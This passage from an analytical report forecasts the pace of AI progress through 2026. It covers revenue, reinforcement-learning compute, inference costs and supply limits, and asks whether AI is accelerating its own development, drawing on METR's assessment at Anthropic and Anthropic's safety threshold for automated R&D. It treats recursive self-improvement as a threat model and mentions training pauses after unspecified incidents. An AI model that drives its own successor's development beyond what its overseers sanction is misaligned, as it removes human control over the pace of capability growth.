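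How long investors will keep funding rapid AI progress depends partly on revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Their revenue had grown 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The paper suggests that the latest surge could be temporary, because it may have come from coding agents becoming good enough for many customers in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue had a similar surge in 2023, when it grew more than tenfold after the launch of ChatGPT, but it grew only threefold in 2024.

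The two companies' revenue is about a seventh of what the four large spenders planned to invest. If revenue tripled every year and investment kept growing by 77%, revenue would catch up in under four years, at close to $6 trillion a year each. The comparison is rough because the four spenders also earn money from AI, but it shows how much current growth depends on confidence in future sales.

### Reinforcement learning as a small budget catching up

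Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 improved greatly on GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, without using much more training compute. OpenAI had added a stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At first, this stage needed very little compute compared with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, so developers could increase the compute used for it much faster than their total computing power grew.

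The compute used for one part of training can grow tenfold within months while it is small, but only until it matches the compute used for the rest. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* made this argument in 2025. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1, released four months earlier. OpenAI kept the absolute amounts secret, and the best clue was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's. Its reinforcement learning cost about $1 million and took an estimated 6 × 10²³ calculations, while the largest complete training runs used more than 10²⁶.

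Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. If reinforcement learning grows at that rate while the rest of the training budget grows fourfold a year, the time it takes to catch up depends little on its starting size.

| Reinforcement learning compared with the rest of training | Months until it catches up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 15 |

A tenfold error in reinforcement learning's starting share of computing power changes the date when its rapid growth must end by only five months. An outsider could therefore forecast that date roughly without knowing the companies' budgets. Once reinforcement learning catches up with the total, its computing power can grow only as fast as the total does, fourfold a year instead of a thousandfold. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain, reinforcement learning's yearly contribution to progress then falls by about four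 fifths.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated how the cost of further gains changes. If pre-training costs 1 and reinforcement learning costs r, the total is 1 + r. The table gives this total for successive tenfold increases in r, using the shares in Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and adding one step beyond them.

| r before the increase | r after the increase | Total training cost multiplies by |
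|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 |

Ord estimated that by November 2025 developers had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would cost nearly a million times as much. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. Ord estimated that matching the larger gain would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Using a longer chain of estimates, he concluded that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He expected one or two more jumps from reinforcement learning before it became too expensive.

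Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that these estimates come from a few points on charts whose scales OpenAI had partly removed. Better algorithms can also increase the gain from each unit of compute. In one set of small experiments, a newer method improved more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older one. Doubling Ord's slope would reduce his millionfold requirement to a thousandfold. Starting from equal budgets, total training compute would then have to rise 500-fold, which would take about four years at fivefold growth a year, compared with about eight years under Ord's original slope. Even four years would be far slower than the gains of 2024 and 2025, which required little additional compute.

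Progress in 2026 counts against the simplest version of the catch-up argument, in which the growth of reinforcement learning is the only cause of the speed-up. Epoch AI had expected reinforcement learning to reach the size of the largest training runs by about 2026 if its rapid growth continued, and xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning budget had already matched pre-training in July 2025. If reinforcement learning were the only cause, progress should have slowed soon afterwards, but the ECI kept rising at about 14 points a year up to September 2026. Globaia lists a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, eight points above the score Epoch AI published for GPT-6 Astra in September. There is no sign yet of the expected slowdown, but one model is weak evidence of a new acceleration, especially since older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch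 AI updates the index.

The argument may still prove right later. Ord thought in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equal budgets, and more efficient algorithms could have extended the gains.

### The cost of longer answers

Reasoning models also use more computing power each time they answer. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with the reasoning model that was probably built from it. Reinforcement learning gave a modest gain when answers stayed the same length, but most of the improvement came from letting the model write about thirty times as much reasoning. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers at every use. If progress depended on ever longer answers, it would eventually become unaffordable. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work, Ord expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027 on.

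Epoch AI objects that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (short pieces of text) to score 27% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total price was still about a third of what it had been. At the fastest rate Epoch AI considers, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. It adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones often do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the real one.

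Falling prices explain how an expensive ability becomes common, but they don't show that developers can afford to set the next benchmark record. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, while much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models.

For the limit Ord has in mind, what matters most is a task's cost relative to its size. A system will use more compute on a ten-hour task than on a ten-minute one, just as a person would charge more for it. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this accounts for part of the rising cost, and that most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable growth in the compute used to answer. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research estimates that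 leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as horizons have lengthened.

Half of these attempts fail, so each success costs about 6% of the human price, not counting the cost of checking the work. That leaves considerable room for costs to grow. Unless cost as a share of the human price starts to rise, the price of longer answers is a weak reason to expect a slowdown on METR's tasks within a year or two.

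### Shortages of chips, memory and power

Supply could become a limit before price does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips, if they all ran the same large open model, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025, depending on how much text each request contained. This capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold a year from a starting level of between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

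At those rates, demand relative to supply almost triples every year. The world was already short of capacity if the lowest supply estimate and the highest demand estimate are right, but with the highest supply and lowest demand estimates, a shortage would take more than four years to arrive. If there is a shortage, Epoch AI expects ordinary users to move to smaller models, while those willing to pay more keep access to the best ones. A shortage would therefore slow the spread of new abilities more than their invention, unless companies diverted chips from research to serve customers.

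Memory particularly constrains agents that work through long documents or programs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million leading models running at once, or billions of efficient smaller ones. Whether that is enough depends on how many agents companies want to run and how much memory each one needs.

Electricity and construction also affect the timing of large training runs. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and computation per watt grows 40% a year, power use still grows tenfold in about four years. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expects growth to return to the earlier trend, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The largest site could therefore barely grow for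 a year without having reached a lasting limit, much as solar prices stopped falling for a time when purified silicon was scarce.

METR, which had an unusually close view of these constraints at Anthropic, found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, according to a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. METR was not confident in this assessment because it had changed several times as new information arrived. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The finding is a reason to doubt an imminent slowdown, but outsiders cannot check it.

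### What slower compute growth would do to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how far a limit on compute would slow METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and A measures how efficiently algorithms use training compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, and F is a power law, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's.

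In the model, a compute slowdown would have a double effect because developers would have less computing power both for training and for discovering better methods. In the earlier example, growth in computing power fell from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year when spending slowed. That cuts the growth rate by more than half and would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about nine months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years, because more of the remaining progress would fall in the slow period.

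One test of the model used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains language models that share methods but differ in training compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. This supports the power law but provides no evidence for the second equation, because the test held algorithms constant.

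The speed-up since 2024 is a problem for the model because the horizon's growth rate roughly doubled while compute growth did not, so the two rates did not stay proportional. Whitfill and colleagues fitted the model to a constant seven-month doubling time and assumed that research labour, human or artificial, does not limit algorithmic progress. If either assumption fails, their dates could be too late. A compute slowdown would still slow progress unless better methods made up the difference.

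### Four explanations for the jump in early 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, released in early 2026, is a useful test of this reasoning. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offers four explanations, each of which leads to a different forecast. The table adds some predictions that follow from his account.

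| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Chance, or Anthropic catching up with competitors | Its later models return to the industry's trend |
| An unusually large training run | Progress slows until Anthropic can afford another comparable increase |
| General skills for long tasks | Scores on long, independent tasks keep accelerating, while other scores may not |
| AI that makes researchers more productive | Progress speeds up on many kinds of task and accelerates further as the tools improve |

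Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance or catching up, and a large training run. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested that the model was about five times larger. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, an extra fivefold increase brings forward a year's growth. Anthropic could not repeat that every few months, so this would be a one-time jump.

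METR's later findings weaken this explanation but don't eliminate it. They concern the growth of training compute since October 2025, so one large training run could still account for much of the gain in Mythos. The evidence that Anthropic was catching up is also mixed. According to Globaia, METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. The lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind in 2025, but too low if its competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

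The hope behind the idea of general skills is that a system able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks could also do so over several months. A reader of Todd's article objected that junior programmers can finish a feature that takes several weeks without being able to direct a large project for a year. METR's tasks were too short to settle the matter for Mythos. Todd doubted that more productive researchers had caused the jump, because he thought realistic productivity gains were too small to triple the pace. METR's November study makes higher productivity a more plausible explanation for the months that followed.

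### Slowing down by choice

Companies can also slow progress deliberately. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another incident, and later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

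A two-week pause is too short to show up in capability measurements. With a four-month doubling time, it would leave the time horizon about 8% lower than without the pause, a difference far smaller than METR's margin of error. A six-month pause would visibly flatten the curve, making it look like the top of an S-curve even though developers might still have plenty of chips, money and ideas.

The end of a long pause could be just as misleading. If companies released several delayed models within a few weeks, public scores would rise sharply even if research had continued at a steady pace. Plotting models by the date they finished training would remove this effect, but companies rarely publish those dates.

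Data on inputs such as chip purchases can help distinguish a deliberate slowdown from a forced one. If companies keep buying chips and could train larger models but choose not to, slower progress is weak evidence of a natural limit. If chip purchases fall and larger runs stop producing better models, a limit is more likely. Company announcements are not enough to settle the question, because companies may have reasons to describe a shortage of compute as caution.

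## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Acceleration can slow when money, chips or the easy gains from a new training method run short. It could last longer if better AI does more AI research, because the next system would then arrive sooner and could do even more of that research. Population growth and new ideas once reinforced each other in a similar way, until birth rates fell.

The Indian Express describes "recursive self-improvement" as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention. A weaker feedback loop starts much earlier, as soon as AI makes human researchers faster, and the dispute is mostly about how strong that loop is.

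### When the loop would sustain itself

Economists often describe research with an equation of the kind that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−b) · R^a

A is AI capability, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. With a = 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by about 52% instead of 100%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as capability rises. With b = 0.5, each doubling of capability cuts the growth rate from a given effort by about 29%.

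If AI systems do all the research, and doubling their capability doubles the research effort, then R = A and the growth rate of A is c · A^(a−b). Each doubling then takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, this factor is 0.93, so the doublings get shorter. With the values swapped, it is 1.07 and they get longer. Every case in the table starts with a doubling time of four months.

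| Growth since the start | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | a = b | a = 0.5, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (3 doublings) | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 30 months | 40 months | 56 months |
| 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 45 months | 80 months | 167 months |

In the first column, capability would become infinite after 60 months, so the equation must stop applying before then. In the last column, the loop fades even though AI does all the research there too. The two cases reach their third doubling less than two months apart, and no existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to distinguish them.

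The ratio a/b is the returns to research, or how many times performance doubles when effort doubles once. Acceleration continues if the ratio is above 1. Small differences in the ratio have large effects. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the ratio is 2 and capability becomes infinite after about 21 months instead of 60.

At present people do much of the research and AI helps them. Suppose each doubling of AI capability multiplies what researchers achieve by 2^s, while the other inputs, such as staff and computing power, grow at a steady rate n. The strength of the loop is then

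L = s · a/b

and as long as L is below 1, the growth rate of capability eventually settles at

(a/b) · n / (1 − L)

| Loop strength L | Long-run growth rate compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

A loop of strength 0.5 doubles the pace of progress but doesn't keep raising it. Of the four growth patterns, this is a faster steady rate, and it would still fall if budgets stopped growing. Evidence that AI has made research faster is therefore compatible with a loop far too weak to sustain itself.

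### Harder ideas, experiments and training time

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

If the equation above is right, this suggests that an AI research loop would not fizzle out, although people often cite it as a reason to expect that it would. An 18-fold rise in effort is about four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of performance, a return of 5, which is far above the threshold of 1. If chips could have designed their successors, with twice the transistors doing twice the research, the growth of computing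 would have sped up by itself. The figure of 5 is probably too high, since chip makers also benefited from research that Bloom and colleagues did not count, but a loop can sustain itself even when the research effort required rises steeply.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) applied similar reasoning to AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and considered it plausible that the returns are high enough for progress to feed itself. But AI companies hired more researchers and gave them far more computing power for experiments at the same time. If both contributed, an estimate that compares software progress only with the number of researchers overstates the researchers' contribution.

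AI can supply research labour much more easily than it can supply chips. Suppose labour and computing power contribute equally to research effort, and AI doubles the labour while computing power stays the same. With a = 0.6, the exponent on labour alone is only 0.3. If b is 0.5, each doubling then takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the feedback loop slows down. It would have sustained itself if AI had supplied both inputs. The outcome also depends on how well clever experiments can replace large ones, much as Nordhaus's result depended on how well capital can replace labour.

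Training takes time as well. A model can't help build its successor until it exists, so the length of a training run limits how quickly the cycle can repeat. Development does not seem close to that limit. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Training runs can also overlap, and a company can improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

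Economists who have studied the loop directly are mostly cautious. In July 2026 METR introduced a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough to do so. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) find diminishing returns, which means that b is above zero, but the loop can still sustain itself if a is larger than b.

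### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Estimates of a and b rely on data from before AI did much research. Taking a more direct approach, METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November.

METR had reason to expect little acceleration, because if progress gets harder and depends on growing computing power, a clear speedup requires a remarkable increase in something else. Yet most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

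METR had unusually broad access. According to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, it saw the benchmark scores of internal models, records of how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used computing power, staff numbers, surveys and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. It held about fifteen interviews with key staff, and the two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration met with METR frequently. The full report is about 100 pages long.

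The main published evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025. Infobae gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers the statistical noise in the scores. METR's wider overall range, 1.3 to 3, also has to allow for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

Six weeks before the assessment came out, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had given a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Mowshowitz recalls. The card for Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7, and newer, unreleased models raised METR's figure to 1.9. These three estimates share most of their data, so they are not independent evidence that the pace is still rising. Each one adds a few strong models to the end of the same series, so a single good model can raise all later estimates.

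Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Almost every version still showed progress at around twice the old pace. These checks are good evidence that the speed-up in the index is real. They can't show whether the growth rate is still rising, because they compare one period with another.

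### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. The pace without AI would then have been about 1.2, so AI would have made research about 1.6 times as fast.

METR reached the 80% figure partly by elimination. It had already ruled out faster compute growth. The other obvious candidates were hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, which could have started the acceleration but, according to Rodriguez, could not explain why it lasted. METR believes these causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The timing is also consistent with a contribution from AI, because the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But elimination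 is a weak method when nobody has a full list of causes, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure.

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

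According to the equation, a 12-fold rise in research effort, with everything else unchanged, would double the pace of progress only if a = 0.28. Extra effort would then help much less than in the examples above, and a self-sustaining loop would be unlikely. With a = 0.6, the same rise would have made progress more than four times as fast. Either the employees exaggerate, or something other than their labour, such as computing power for experiments, now holds research back.

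There are good reasons to think that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the experiment shows how unreliable such impressions can be. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a related objection to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

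Counts of code don't depend on people's impressions, but they can overstate gains in productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if coding accounts for a third of a researcher's contribution and output follows the usual economic formula (Cobb–Douglas), eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3) = 2. The inference assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, but AI systems often write more lines than they need. Kwa says that others at METR disagree.

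Anthropic also estimates the share of its research that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

But the share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly, the rest would still take three quarters of the original time, so research would go only a third faster. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the tasks that still need people could limit the speedup to tenfold. METR's staff heard that most of the acceleration so far came from AI assisting researchers, which the share of AI-led work doesn't include. They also saw some signs that fully autonomous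 contributions would soon matter more.

### Disputes over the doubled pace

According to Rodriguez, Toby Ord instead treats Claude Mythos as a one-time jump in the index from a large training run, an explanation Todd had also found plausible. Without the jump, the index rises only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's figures make Ord's reading plausible. The company fitted a line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, about five months of progress at the old rate. The later, smaller Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. A year at 1.9 times the old pace would add about 26 points. Subtracting a 5.8-point jump leaves about 20, or about 1.5 times the old pace, close to Ord's figure.

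The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the scores, which are only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Rodriguez adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubled pace more seriously. That answer is fair, but outsiders cannot use evidence they haven't seen, and METR itself says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

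The comparison with competitors also lowers METR's estimate to 1.4, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic was merely catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked this against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

METR lists further reasons its estimate may be too high. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace was 25% faster, a speed-up of 1.9 falls to about 1.5. The index also concentrates on easily checked tasks.

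METR also saw hints that some growth rates had risen again recently, and it thinks the index has sometimes understated real effects. For example, mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. If his explanation is true, the redactions are a small piece of evidence for a speedup, because they suggest Anthropic believes it has found methods that work. But Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, which gives it an interest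 in appearing to have such methods.

The assessment changed some informed opinions. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but according to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong. Such changes of mind show that the result was unexpected, but they add little independent support for it, since most of these people were reacting to the same published figures.

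### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. The company's statements about it changed quickly in 2026.

Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez. The difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so whether the speedup had reached 2 depended on rounding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

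On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, dated the next day, said the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the card's assessment covers one model, while the filing's is based on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expects from future models.

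The filing is therefore partly a forecast. It shows that people with access to the redacted data expect the faster pace to last, which is some evidence that it will, but it doesn't report a new measurement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too few people and poorly framed questions.

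### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In his view, keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially growing resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

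In the equation, if b is above zero, research gets harder over time, and the growth rate falls unless research effort keeps rising. A rising share of AI in research therefore doesn't prove that progress is accelerating, because the extra effort may only offset the growing difficulty and keep the pace the same.

If "strength" means L in the table above, Naam's estimate corresponds to 0.1 to 0.2, and AI would make long-run progress 11–25% faster. METR's central figures imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 60% faster, which would correspond to an L of almost 0.4. The same calculation gives a little under 0.2, within Naam's range, at the bottom of METR's range, where the total speed-up is 1.3, and just over 0.5 at the top, where it is 3. The comparison is rough because the formula applies only once growth has settled, and Anthropic's may not have. Still, the two sides are closer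 than their headlines suggest, and all of these values are below 1.

L could rise, however, because it depends on how much of the research AI can do, which is changing quickly. Naam's estimate uses data from before METR's assessment, and he grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay, remained agnostic because the argument rests on many assumptions.

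In November Naam looked at data on real work inside AI companies. He converted the best capability score on 1 September into a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's central estimate for its own research tasks was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes, or 177 times shorter.

Much of this gap depends on which models are compared. When Naam matches the benchmark estimate to the models that the companies used, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. METR's 80% horizons may also be too long. If Moss is right that they are about ten times too long, only a three- or fourfold gap would remain. Barry's similar model suggests the opposite, so nobody yet knows how much of the gap comes from the messiness of real work.

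Naam answers three objections from critics in an addendum, including that the capability index may be a poor basis for the conversion. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so their data are weak evidence about Anthropic. Only comparable figures from Anthropic could settle this objection, and Naam criticises the company for not publishing them.

The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible, and even a modest share of them can greatly shorten a model's horizon. Suppose that 15% of tasks at every length cannot be completed, perhaps because the instructions make no sense. To reach 80% overall, a model must then succeed at 94% of the others. On the kind of success curve METR uses, this shortens the horizon by the same factor as raising the standard from 50% to 80%. If the 80% horizon would otherwise be a fifth of the 50% horizon, it drops to a twenty-fifth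 of it. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no model can reach the 80% standard.

A constant share of impossible tasks shortens every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the growth rate. It can explain why the horizons inside OpenAI are short, but not why the gap to the benchmarks widened between June and October. The gap could have widened because better models were given harder tasks. If the tasks did not change, Naam's data show that progress really was slower than the benchmarks indicate.

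### Faster research with unreliable systems

Naam's data and METR's finding concern different things, though they seem to contradict each other. Naam looks at how long a task AI can complete reliably, while METR estimates how fast a company's models improve, mostly with people still in charge.

Unreliable help can speed up research a great deal when its output is quick to check. An Anthropic researcher told METR that the team had found very promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which ones worked. If each attempt has a 30% chance of producing something useful, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one useful result. The same system would fail those tasks under a time horizon that requires 80% success. Most of the advantage disappears when checking a result takes as long as producing it, as with a long experiment or a subtle argument.

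The scenario *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how AI research might become automated, overestimated the length of real tasks that AI could do reliably by a factor of more than 100, on Naam's figures. Yet it forecast that research would not reach the pace METR found until early 2027, which was a few months too late. Evidently, the pace could double for the first time without AI that does long tasks reliably. The next doubling may require such AI, because people can check only so much work, and waiting for their checks would hold back a loop in which AI supplies nearly all the effort.

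Anthropic has since taken steps that would slow the loop slightly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor, but might be able to "in the near future".

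If a new internal model arrives about every six weeks, 14 days is a third of the time between models. The effect on progress would be much smaller, since researchers can keep using the previous model. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify either the delay or the waiting period, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

The waiting period could still produce useful data. If each new model makes research much faster, capability work should speed up noticeably when the 14 days end. Anthropic could measure that difference several times a year on comparable projects, which would involve far less guesswork than polling its employees.
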